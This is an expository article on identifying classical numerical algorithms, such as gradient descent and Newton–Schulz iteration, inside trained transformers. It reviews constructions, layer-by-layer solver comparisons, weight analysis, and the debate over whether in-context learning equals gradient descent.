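# Identifying classical numerical algorithms inside trained transformers

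## What it means for a transformer to carry out a numerical algorithm

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It passes a list of vectors through a stack of layers and returns a prediction. Numbers called weights determine what each layer does, and training adjusts them over many examples until the predictions are close to the correct answers. Researchers also train small transformers on problems from numerical linear algebra, where the network receives a system of equations, or a matrix with a missing part, and has to return the solution. Some networks learn to solve these problems even though the training data contain only problems and answers, without the good procedures found in textbooks. Identifying the algorithm inside such a network means working out which procedure its layers carry out and writing it down in a form that others can check.

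Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained a network to fill in missing entries. They generated matrices of low rank, in which a few underlying rows generate all the others, cut each matrix into four blocks and hid the block $D$:

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}A & C\\ B & D\end{bmatrix}$$

$A$ was $18\times18$ and $D$ was $2\times2$. Leaving noise aside, $A$ had the same rank as the whole matrix, so the visible blocks determine the hidden one by $D=BA^{\dagger}C$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The network learned to fill in $D$ from the visible blocks without being given this formula, through training that reduced the squared difference between its output and the true $D$. Simplifying the trained weights reduced the computation to a two-line rule that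 had the same form at every layer. An explicit program running this rule reproduced the network's internal state layer by layer, with a mean squared difference below $6\times10^{-4}$.

A trained transformer's method does not always resemble a familiar algorithm so closely. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) studies a network trained on linear systems $Xw=y$ with 15 unknowns. Given only $X$, $y$ and a further vector $x_q$, the network had to predict $x_q^\top w$. Each problem used a freshly drawn $X$ and $w$, so memorising one solution would not have helped with the next. The trained network became more accurate with depth, but its errors shrank in a different pattern from those of two standard solvers given the same number of iterations.

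Both are examples of in-context learning, in which the network solves a new problem from the data in its input without changing its weights. Any solving must therefore happen as the data passes through the layers.

### Layers as matrix operations

The input vectors of a transformer are called tokens. For a numerical problem, it is convenient to stack them as the rows of a matrix $Z$. In the linear-system task, each row except the last holds one equation, with the coefficients $x_i$ followed by the right-hand side $y_i$. The last row holds $x_q$ followed by a zero where the answer should appear. Other researchers write tokens as columns, which only transposes the formulas.

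A layer does not replace $Z$ outright. It computes a correction and adds it:

$$Z_{\ell+1}=Z_\ell+F_\ell(Z_\ell)$$

Researchers call this the residual connection. The correction comes mainly from attention, an operation that compares every token with every other and then mixes the tokens according to the resulting scores. Leaving out details such as masks, which block some comparisons, attention with tokens as rows has the form

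$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z)=\left(ZW_QW_K^\top Z^\top\right)ZW_VW_P$$

where the four matrices $W$ are learned weights. The bracket holds the scores, one for each pair of tokens. An ordinary transformer passes them through the softmax function, which turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The formula above omits that step and gives what the literature calls linear attention. The name is slightly misleading, since $Z$ appears three times and the output is a cubic polynomial in the data. In the matrix-completion network, for example, the correction to the block $A$ is a multiple of $AA^\top A$.

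Attention suits linear algebra because many solvers use inner products between data vectors, and the score matrix consists almost entirely of these products. The degree of the polynomial also grows quickly with depth. A cubic applied to a cubic has degree nine, and $L$ layers can reach degree $3^L$. Full transformers also include a small network that transforms each token separately, but many studies of numerical algorithms remove it to keep the algebra tractable.

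Under repeated cubic products, large entries grow fast and small ones vanish. Normalisation keeps the numbers in range by rescaling the vectors to a standard size after a layer. In *Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow*, Cheng, Carin and Sra (2024) trained linear transformers on graph problems and divided parts of the state by their norm after every layer. They report that training became very difficult beyond five layers without this step. The rescaling also discards the overall size of the answer, so they judged their networks only on its direction.

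An iterative solver repeatedly computes a correction from the data and adds it to its current estimate. A stack of transformer layers outwardly resembles this process, which suggests that one layer may perform one iteration and that a deeper network is a solver that can take more steps. The correspondence is closest in a looped transformer, which applies one layer or block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, so the update rule cannot change between passes. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it can use a different step size or a different rule in each.

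### Gradient descent and Newton–Schulz iteration

Least squares is the problem that most of this research uses. Given examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, and target values $y$, it asks for the vector $w$ that minimises

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2$$

With $S=X^\top X$, the solution is $w=S^{\dagger}X^\top y$. If several vectors fit equally well, this formula gives the shortest.

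Gradient descent starts at $w_0=0$ and moves a little way downhill at each step. Its update rule, the formula that turns one state into the next, is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,(Sw_k-X^\top y)$$

where the step size $\eta$ absorbs the factor $1/n$. Each step multiplies the remaining error by $I-\eta S$. Along directions in which $S$ has a large eigenvalue the error disappears quickly, and along directions with a small eigenvalue it hardly moves. The condition number $\kappa(S)$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $S$, measures how uneven the directions are. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa(S)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

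Newton–Schulz iteration, which some papers call iterative Newton, builds up an approximation $M_k$ to the inverse of $S$ and reads the solution off it:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y$$

The iteration can start from $M_0=\alpha S$ with a small enough positive $\alpha$. To see why it converges, suppose that $S$ is invertible and let $E_k=I-SM_k$ measure how far $M_k$ is from the inverse. Substituting the update rule gives $E_{k+1}=E_k^2$, so every step squares the error. An error factor of 0.99 takes seven squarings to fall below 0.3, and three more bring it under 0.0001. The number of steps is on the order of $\log\kappa(S)+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where the first term comes from the slow start and the second from the fast finish.

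The gap is large in practice. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests problems whose data covariance matrix has condition number 100. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge, compared with 21 iterations in its Newton run. Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only gradients, while Newton–Schulz is second-order because $M_k$ carries information about the curvature of the loss. Conjugate gradients is a third standard candidate for symmetric systems with positive eigenvalues. It uses only matrix-vector products, but chooses each search direction to preserve progress along the earlier ones, and needs roughly $\sqrt{\kappa}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

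### One gradient step in one attention layer

A transformer that receives pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ has no obvious place to store the weights $w$ of a linear model, but *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can carry out gradient descent by updating the targets instead. If a gradient step changes $w$ by $\Delta w$, the prediction for $x_j$ changes by $\Delta w^\top x_j$. Subtracting that amount from the target $y_j$ while keeping $w$ fixed leaves exactly the same error.

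Starting from $w_0=0$, and again with $1/n$ absorbed in the step size, the change is $\Delta w=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$. Each target then becomes

$$y_j\;\leftarrow\;y_j-\eta\sum_i (x_i^\top x_j)\,y_i$$

This is a linear attention layer with a residual connection. The inner products $x_i^\top x_j$ are the attention scores, the $y_i$ are the values, and the weights encode the minus sign and step size. The query token's target slot starts at zero, receives the same update, and ends up holding the negative of the prediction.

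Consider two examples with $x=1,2$ and $y=3,6$, so the hidden rule is $y=3x$, and let $\eta=0.1$. The first layer computes $\Delta w=0.1\,(1\cdot3+2\cdot6)=1.5$. This reduces the stored targets to 1.5 and 3 and puts $-6$ in the slot of a query at $x=4$, which represents a prediction of 6. The second layer applies the same operation to the reduced targets, computes $\Delta w=0.75$ and moves the prediction to 9. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 12. Every layer exactly matches a step of gradient descent, although no token holds the value of $w$.

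### Function, algorithm and realisation

The example distinguishes three meanings of "what the network does". The *function* is the mapping from each problem to the answer the network returns. The *algorithm* is the series of steps the network takes to reach that answer. The *realisation* is the particular weights and internal coordinates with which it carries out those steps.

The neuroscientist David Marr made this division before transformers existed, distinguishing computational, algorithmic and implementation levels in the study of the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends the same levels for studying artificial networks. In theoretical computer science, *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places algorithms between programs and functions. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, are different algorithms that compute the same function, sorting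 a list, and programmers can write many different programs for each.

For least squares, the function a transformer computes does not determine its algorithm, because any solver that runs to convergence returns the same $w$, however many steps it takes. Fu and colleagues found that the last few layers of their trained transformer essentially compute the least-squares solution. Newton–Schulz iteration also reaches this solution, as does gradient descent if it runs long enough, so the two methods cannot be distinguished by their final answers.

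Stopping the solvers early may not be enough to tell them apart. If Newton–Schulz starts from $M_0=\eta I$ instead of $\alpha S$, its error after $k$ steps is $(I-\eta S)^{2^k}$, the same as that of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps. Ten steps of Newton–Schulz therefore give the same unfinished answer as 1,024 steps of gradient descent on every problem. The methods still differ in the number of steps and in what they store. Newton–Schulz keeps an approximate inverse, which is a matrix, while gradient descent keeps a vector.

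Two networks can run the same algorithm with different weights. In the gradient-descent layer of von Oswald and colleagues, the weight matrices affect the output only through two products. Doubling one product and halving the other changes the weights without changing any step of the computation.

Applying the scheme to a neural network takes some judgement because the weights serve as both program and machine, whereas a conventional program has source code that exists apart from the machine. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Whoever extracts an algorithm must decide which features of the weights to keep and which to treat as incidental. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no single criterion could settle when two programs share an algorithm.

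### What an architecture can run and what training finds

Much of the early evidence for numerical algorithms in transformers consists of constructions, in which a researcher chooses the weights by hand and proves that the resulting network runs a given method. Such a proof shows that the architecture can run the method, but not that a trained network does, because training may produce quite different weights.

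Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, went furthest in constructing transformers that run algorithms. Their input contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad. On each pass through a loop, a block of layers fetches one instruction, copies the relevant data to the scratchpad, computes and writes the result back. A block of 13 layers can run a program that inverts a matrix by Newton's method to any desired accuracy. Fu and colleagues describe this as 13 looped layers for each Newton iteration, but an iteration of the program as written takes six instructions (multiply, subtract, transpose, multiply, count, jump), and therefore six passes through the block, or 78 layer applications.

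This design breaks the link between layers and iterations, and it shows that weights alone need not determine the algorithm. If a block has the necessary arithmetic built in, a different program in the input makes the same weights carry out the power method, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeated multiplication. Someone who examined only the weights would find an interpreter for programs but no sign of Newton's method. Giannou and colleagues caution that their way of designing networks has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

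Fu and colleagues later fitted $k$ Newton steps into $k+8$ layers: three to set up $M_0$, one for each step and five to read out the prediction. This leaner construction still differs from the network they trained. Their proof uses attention with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and lets every token attend to every other, whereas the trained model used softmax and let tokens attend only to earlier positions. *NLAFormer* (2025) similarly shows that one iteration of conjugate gradients fits into a single layer with two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation).

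The graph constructions of Cheng and colleagues show that transformers built from the same kind of layer can solve the same problem with different algorithms. Their main problem is to find the electric potentials in a network of resistors, given the current that enters or leaves at each node. This amounts to solving a linear system in the graph Laplacian, $\mathcal{L}$. In one hand-built linear transformer, each layer performs a gradient-descent step, and the bound on the error after $L$ layers shrinks like $\exp(-\delta L\lambda_{\min}/2)$, where $\delta$ is the step size and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $\mathcal{L}$. In another, each layer multiplies in a further factor of a polynomial that approximates the pseudo-inverse of $\mathcal{L}$, and the error bound shrinks like $\exp(-\delta 2^L\lambda_{\min})$. At ten layers, the exponent is $-5\delta\lambda_{\min}$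 in the first network and $-1{,}024\delta\lambda_{\min}$ in the second. The second network needs a differently arranged input and uses more memory on sparse graphs.

Another construction finds the top $k$ eigenvectors of the Laplacian by subspace iteration, a version of the power method that works on several vectors at once. Each iteration takes $k+1$ layers, one to multiply the vectors by $\mathcal{L}$ and $k$ to make them perpendicular again.

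Cheng and colleagues also trained networks on random graphs with ten nodes and plotted the loss against the number of layers. For the electric-flow problem, the loss appeared to fall exponentially with depth, as it would under gradient descent. This shows that training can find good solutions, and more of them as depth grows. But any solver that removes a constant fraction of the error per layer would produce the same curve, so the result does not single out gradient descent. The trained networks also included normalisation, which the gradient-descent construction lacks.

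Showing that training finds an algorithm takes a different kind of argument from showing that a transformer can implement it. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that Akyürek and colleagues had built gradient descent into a chain of transformer layers, but that it was unclear whether optimisation ever arrives at those weights. Von Oswald and colleagues use a simpler construction, and when they trained single linear attention layers on regression, the learned weights matched it. Occasionally the evidence is a theorem. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that, for a simplified looped model, training converges to the power method with one step per layer. General results about the expressive power of transformers do not show what training finds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls universality "a possibility result,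 not a training guarantee".

### What counts as evidence

Researchers use four kinds of evidence about a trained network, of which its outputs are the most accessible. They can compare its predictions with those of a known solver, preferably on problems where the candidate solvers give different predictions, such as systems with a large condition number. Fu and colleagues obtained a prediction from each layer by retraining the final readout for that layer and keeping all other weights fixed. Comparing this sequence of predictions with a solver's iterates tests the rate of convergence as well as the final prediction.

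Weights give more direct access to the update rule, at least in small networks. In the linear-system study, Lutz and colleagues replaced the learned weight products in every layer with a simple two-parameter form. The simplified network's predictions stayed close to the original's, with $R^2$ above 0.98. This kind of test measures faithfulness, the degree to which an extracted algorithm reproduces the network's behavior. It is most convincing when it also compares internal states, because two procedures can reach the same answer through different steps.

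Algorithms also differ in the intermediate quantities they must compute on the way to the answer. Newton–Schulz needs an approximate inverse, or at least its product with the data, while gradient descent never forms one. A researcher can train a probe, usually a linear model, to recover such a quantity from the network's activations, the numbers that the layers pass along. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it.

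Interventions test whether the network uses an internal quantity. The researcher changes the quantity partway through the computation and compares the new output with the one the candidate algorithm would produce. In the two-example network above, the first layer leaves targets of 1.5 and 3 and a prediction of 6. If the researcher resets the targets to their original values, 3 and 6, a second layer running gradient descent would add 6 to the prediction instead of 3, making the output 12. If the output stays at 9, either the network is not running gradient descent or it stores the remaining errors somewhere else.

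## Comparing a network's predictions with those of known solvers

A network's outputs are the easiest evidence to collect, since a researcher can run the network and a textbook solver on the same problems without analyzing the weights. Comparing final answers does little to distinguish solvers, because all solvers that have converged give the same answer. Fu and colleagues therefore compared intermediate answers, reading a prediction out of every layer of a trained transformer and looking for the solver and number of steps that most closely matched it.

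Their network used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and about 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on linear regression problems in 20 dimensions. For each problem they drew a hidden weight vector $w^*$ and inputs $x_i$ from Gaussian distributions and set $y_i=w^{*\top}x_i$, without noise. A sequence held up to 40 examples, and the network had to predict each target from the examples before it. Fewer than 20 examples do not determine $w^*$, so even a perfect solver makes errors early in a sequence.

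### Matching layers to solver steps

The network normally makes its prediction after the last layer, where a readout $u^\top h+v$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a number. Fu and colleagues fitted a new $u$ and $v$ for each layer, which gave them 12 predictions for every problem. Like any probe, a refitted readout may use information that later layers do not use.

To compare two methods, they first collected each method's errors along a sequence. If $A(x_{t+1})$ is the prediction of method $A$ after $t$ examples, its error vector is

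$$e(A)=\big(A(x_2)-y_2,\;\dots,\;A(x_{n+1})-y_{n+1}\big)$$

and the similarity of errors is the average cosine between two such vectors over many random sequences:

$$\mathrm{SimE}(A,B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e(A)^\top e(B)}{\lVert e(A)\rVert\,\lVert e(B)\rVert}\right]$$

A value of 1 means that the two methods always err in the same proportions.

Another measure compares weight vectors. A solver produces an explicit estimate of $w$, while a transformer only produces predictions, so Fu and colleagues worked backwards. They kept the $t$ examples fixed, asked for predictions on many new inputs, stacked the inputs as rows of $\tilde X$ and the predictions as $\tilde Y$, and fitted the linear rule that best explains them:

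$$\tilde w_t(A)=(\tilde X^\top\tilde X)^{-1}\tilde X^\top\tilde Y$$

The similarity of induced weights is the cosine between $\tilde w_t(A)$ and $\tilde w_t(B)$, averaged over $t$ and over random sequences.

The last ingredient is the best-matching number of steps. For layer $\ell$ of the network and a solver $B$, it is the number of steps that maximises the chosen similarity:

$$p_B(\ell)=\arg\max_p\;\mathrm{Sim}\big(\text{layer }\ell,\;B\text{ after }p\text{ steps}\big)$$

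Plotting all the similarities gives a heatmap with layers along one side and solver steps along the other. If the best matches lie on a straight line, the network and the solver converge at the same rate, up to a constant number of steps per layer.

Error similarity and induced-weight similarity can disagree badly. At layers 1 and 2, the network's errors have a similarity of about 0.95 with those of a single gradient step, yet the induced weights are almost unrelated, with cosines of 0.07 and roughly zero. The errors are similar because any method that has barely started predicts values near zero, so its error is close to $-y$. Error similarity can also mislead in the last layers. Once a method has nearly converged, its errors after 20 examples almost vanish, so the cosine depends mostly on earlier positions, where there are too few examples to determine the answer.

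### What the heatmaps contain

In the middle of the network, the best-matching number of Newton–Schulz steps increases by about three per layer. Layers 3 to 7 best match the solver after 2, 5, 8, 10 and 14 steps respectively, and layer 9 after 20. The trend then flattens because both the network and the solver have reached the least-squares solution. The table gives the best-matching number of steps for selected layers, with the similarity of errors in brackets.

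| Layer | Newton–Schulz | Conjugate gradients | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | 1 (0.870) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | 50 (0.905) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12–18 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 or more (0.994) | about 900 (0.986) |
| 12 | 21 (0.994) | 36 or more (0.994) | about 1,250 (0.987) |

Conjugate gradients match the network as well as Newton–Schulz does, and gradient descent comes close, so the similarity scores hardly favour any solver. Gradient descent's lower scores at the early layers may partly reflect a coarse search, since its heatmap includes only 1 step and multiples of 50. The solvers differ much more in how many steps they take to match each layer. Between layers 7 and 9, the best match with gradient descent moves from about 200 steps to about 900, so each of these layers makes as much progress as several hundred gradient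 steps.

The contrast is sharper in the experiment with condition number 100. Fu and colleagues set half of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues to 100 and half to 1, and drew new eigenvectors at random for every sequence. With fixed eigenvectors, the network could have learned a single rescaling that makes every problem easy. The network still reached the least-squares solution within its 12 layers. At layer 6, its errors had a similarity of 0.977 to those of 13 Newton–Schulz steps and 0.978 to those of around 700 gradient steps. At layer 7, the similarities were 0.982 for 18 Newton–Schulz steps and 0.984 for about 2,300 gradient steps. Ranking the solvers by similarity alone would favor gradient descent, but the margin is too small to be meaningful.

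Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with one head per layer, with 24 layers and with a little noise in the targets. They found a different pattern in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which updates its estimate using only the newest example. The LSTM's similarity score was 0.954 for online gradient descent and 0.920 for Newton–Schulz, while the transformer's scores were 0.806 and 0.991. The method can therefore distinguish some algorithms, at least when only one of them loses information from older examples.

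### Why Newton–Schulz and gradient descent give the same answers

The similarities are so close while the step counts are so far apart because $k$ Newton–Schulz steps can do the work of $2^k$ gradient steps. Writing out the two estimates shows that the match is exact. Let $E=I-\eta S$. Gradient descent from $w_0=0$ adds one power of $E$ at each step, so after $m$ steps

$$w_m=\eta\,(I+E+E^2+\dots+E^{m-1})\,X^\top y$$

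Now start Newton–Schulz iteration from $M_0=\eta I$, so that $I-SM_k=E^{2^k}$. Factoring the update rule gives

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k=M_k\,(I+E^{2^k})$$

and therefore

$$M_k=\eta\,(I+E)(I+E^2)(I+E^4)\cdots(I+E^{2^{k-1}})=\eta\,(I+E+E^2+\dots+E^{2^k-1})$$

Multiplying out the brackets produces each power once, because every whole number has exactly one binary expansion. The estimate $M_kX^\top y$ therefore equals $w_{2^k}$, the result of $2^k$ gradient steps from zero. This holds for every dataset, including those where $S$ has no inverse.

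With $\eta=1$ and no eigenvalue of $S$ above 1, each gradient step multiplies the error by 0.9 in a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue 0.1. Newton–Schulz starts with an error of 0.9 in that direction and squares it at each step, giving 0.81, 0.656, 0.430, 0.185 and 0.034 over five steps. Gradient descent needs 32 steps to reach the same error, since $0.9^{32}\approx0.034$. One more step reduces the error to 0.0012 with Newton–Schulz, but only to 0.031 with gradient descent.

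If a network ran this version of Newton–Schulz exactly, one step per layer, its predictions after successive layers would exactly match those of gradient descent after 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. The number of matching gradient descent steps therefore grows exponentially with the number of Newton–Schulz steps, and Fu and colleagues found an exponential trend when they compared the two solvers directly, without a transformer. Outputs alone cannot distinguish the two methods, but progress per layer can if each layer can perform only a limited number of gradient steps.

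Fu and colleagues actually started their solver from $M_0=\alpha S$, which changes the partner in the identity. The same algebra, with $E=I-\alpha S^2$, shows that $k$ steps now match $2^k$ steps of a preconditioned gradient descent, one that multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix before using it:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\alpha S\,(Sw-X^\top y)$$

This preconditioner slows convergence, because a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $1-\alpha\lambda^2$ of its error per step instead of $1-\eta\lambda$. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, clearing a weak direction takes on the order of $1/\lambda^2$ steps, compared with $1/\lambda$ for plain gradient descent. Newton–Schulz from $\alpha S$ should therefore need roughly twice as many steps as it would from $\eta I$. The ill-conditioned experiment agrees with this estimate. Its 2,000 gradient steps are close to $2^{11}$, which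 suggests 11 Newton–Schulz steps from $\eta I$ and about 22 from $\alpha S$, and the actual run took 21. (The printed choice $\alpha=2/\lVert SS^\top\rVert$ sits exactly on the boundary, where the error along the top eigenvector never shrinks. Any smaller positive value avoids the problem.)

### How much the step counts prove

The step counts rule out the simplest version of the gradient-descent hypothesis, in which each layer performs one step on the raw data. Twelve such steps would leave most of the error in place on an ill-conditioned problem. Ruling out gradient descent altogether would require a limit on how many gradient steps a softmax layer with eight heads and its accompanying small network can perform, and nobody has proved one for this model. Fu and colleagues rely instead on results from optimisation theory, which show that methods using only gradients cannot match the convergence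 rate of Newton's method. They also acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, since GD++, a variant of gradient descent that transforms the input data as well as the targets, can approximate the inverse implicitly and reach second-order rates.

More than one fast method matches the network's predictions. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also matches them with a linear trend from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers "(approximately) implement some second-order method". Limited-memory BFGS and conjugate gradients both converged more slowly than the network. The evidence on conjugate gradients is fairly weak, because the method solves any 20-dimensional system in at most 20 steps with exact arithmetic, which leaves little room to observe its long-run rate.

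The theorem that $k$ Newton–Schulz steps fit into $k+8$ layers makes a second-order method plausible, but the trained network cannot be running the theorem's construction. A 12-layer network built that way can run only four steps, whereas the trained one matches about 21. In the construction, each token carries the vector $M_kx_i$ next to its input $x_i$, so no token stores the approximate inverse $M_k$ as a matrix. Attention subtracts $\tfrac12M_kSM_kx_i$, and the small network that follows doubles the result, which yields $M_{k+1}x_i$. (The printed proof adds two heads whose ReLU scores sum to an absolute value. Reversing the sign of one head's output fixes this.) The required width grows only linearly with the problem's dimension. Consistent with this, one-head networks reached the least-squares solution for 20-dimensional problems when their activation vectors had 32 or 64 entries, and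 failed when they had fewer.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) applies the same counting argument to a much smaller transformer. The regression problem has a slope and an intercept, but the comparison uses a one-parameter version of gradient descent. That version needed four steps to become about as accurate as an implementation of the closed-form solution. A known construction for gradient descent needs a larger network than this one to run even two steps, so the paper concludes that the network probably cannot run four. This conclusion depends on the construction, because a more compact design might fit more steps into the same network.

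### The dispute over pretrained language models

All of these networks were trained only on regression. Ordinary language models instead learn to predict the next word of natural text. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that when such a model reads a few solved examples in its prompt, it implicitly fine-tunes itself on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new examples by gradient descent.

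This argument extends the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which linear attention matches a gradient step. When a linear layer inside a larger network takes a gradient step, the layer's error signals serve as the attention values instead of the targets $y_i$. But this similarity doesn't establish whether the values in a real model contain anything like error signals.

In the regression studies, the network might be using gradient descent to fit a small linear model that exists only in its activations. Dai and colleagues instead compared the effect of the examples with gradient descent on the language model's own weights, which is a much stronger claim. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) separated the two claims and retested the stronger one with the same type of 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same six text-classification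 datasets.

Dai and colleagues measured how each attention layer's output changes when examples are added to the prompt, and how it changes when the model is instead fine-tuned on those examples. Let $h_0$ be a layer's output with neither, $h_{\text{ctx}}$ its output with the examples in the prompt and $h_{\text{ft}}$ its output after fine-tuning. The natural comparison is the cosine between $h_{\text{ctx}}-h_0$ and $h_{\text{ft}}-h_0$. Dai and colleagues scaled all three vectors to length one before subtracting, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this step produces similarity where there was none.

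Their counterexample uses random noise. Suppose $h_0$ has length 1, and add two unrelated noise vectors $r$ and $r'$, each of squared length 3 and perpendicular to $h_0$ and to each other, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly are. The sums $h_0+r$ and $h_0+r'$ both have length 2. After rescaling, the two changes are

$$\frac{h_0+r}{2}-h_0=\frac{r-h_0}{2},\qquad \frac{h_0+r'}{2}-h_0=\frac{r'-h_0}{2}$$

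Both now contain $-h_0$, and their cosine is $1/4$, although the noise vectors are unrelated. The real measurements were in this range, averaging 0.187 over the six datasets with rescaling and 0.102 without it.

A similar problem affected the comparison of attention scores. Dai and colleagues compared the scores themselves, which resemble each other anyway because they start from the same model in both cases. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the scores. They also repeated the measurements on models with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. On the corrected measure for layer outputs, an untrained model or one with only its embeddings and normalisation layers trained scored higher than the fully trained model on four of five datasets. For attention scores, the fully trained model scored higher on three of the five, including one where it led by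 0.31 to 0.05. The claim that untrained models do at least as well therefore holds only for layer outputs.

Deutch and colleagues also noted that a prompt's effect on a layer can depend only on earlier layers, while the gradient that fine-tuning applies to a layer also depends on every later layer. They designed a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and learns from that prediction alone. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for layer outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. These figures are still far from 1, so at most they suggest some looser relation.

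Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, first objected to using regression experiments as evidence about language models. Those experiments show that suitable weights exist, or that training on regression finds them, but not that pretraining on text does. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. The real matrices are much denser. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change of internal coordinates can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that carries out the same computation.

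Shen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent by changing the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so shuffling them changes nothing. An algorithm equivalent to in-context learning would have to react to shuffling exactly as the language model does. The team gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news-classification dataset in ten different orders and measured how much the next-word probabilities varied. The probabilities varied considerably, and more than when the team fine-tuned the model with optimisers that process examples one at a time and so also depend on order. This rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent, but not a model that approximates gradient descent with order-dependent errors, which is a real possibility when each token can attend only to earlier ones.

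Shen and colleagues then compared prompting and fine-tuning directly on four datasets, with one to eight examples. They recorded accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next words, and how closely the probabilities of the shared words agreed. Prompting gave higher accuracy in most settings. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 0.69. The next-word distributions differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt.

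However, Shen and colleagues also found low overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned versions of the model, which differed in learning rate and stage of training. By this measure, two runs of gradient descent can look like different algorithms. To test the weaker idea that the model updates only a small part of itself, they fine-tuned the value matrix of one middle or one late layer, but they could not search all the possible parts. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

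A test closer to the regression experiments would give a pretrained model numerical problems and compare its predictions with a solver's. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes such a test for TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model receives examples of a random linear rule $y=Wx$, and the researchers compare its mean squared error with that of one gradient step from zero and that of GD++. They also planned to try sine waves, which no linear rule fits. The paper reports no outcome for TinyLlama, and its results for pretrained models cover only commercial models on a classification task. A match in mean squared error would be weaker evidence than a match on the measures used by Fu and colleagues, since two methods can have the same average error while making different mistakes on every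 problem.

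## Reading the update rule from the weights

A layer's weights completely determine what it computes, so examining them can settle questions that its outputs leave open. Fu and colleagues matched each layer of their network to a number of solver steps, but they did not give an explicit formula for a layer's computation, in which a few numbers replace the learned matrices. Researchers have found such formulas for small networks, mostly ones with linear attention, because the trained matrices in those networks are nearly diagonal.

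### Comparing a trained layer with a hand-built one

Von Oswald and colleagues started from their hand-built gradient-descent layer. If each token $e_j$ is a column with the input $x_j$ above the target $y_j$, a linear attention layer with one head performs

$$e_j\;\leftarrow\;e_j+PW_V\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n e_ie_i^\top\Big)W_K^\top W_Q\,e_j$$

It makes one gradient step from $w=0$ if the two weight products are

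$$W_K^\top W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad PW_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-\eta/n\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the first product keep the targets out of the scores, and those in the second leave the inputs unchanged.

The team then trained a layer with no such restrictions, on problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with the hand-built layer, whose only free parameter, the step size, they tuned on 10,000 problems. Both layers reached the same loss. On 10,000 new problems, their predictions were nearly the same, as were the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. A single layer's prediction is linear in the query, so each derivative is the weight vector that the layer has implicitly fitted.

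Doubling $W_K^\top W_Q$ and halving $PW_V$ doesn't change the layer's output, so the team rescaled the trained weights before comparing them with the hand-built ones. They divided $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal entries and multiplied $PW_V$ by the same number. They then averaged the rescaled weights with the hand-built ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the trained and hand-built layers. Averaging two networks that work differently usually produces one that performs badly, so this is good evidence of a shared mechanism. After rescaling, the trained matrices also looked similar to the hand-built ones.

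The trained layer also matched gradient descent outside the training conditions. When the team enlarged the inputs, both losses rose together. When they applied the same layer up to 50 times in a row, both methods diverged because the step size suited a single application. With the updates scaled by 0.75, both losses fell steadily together.

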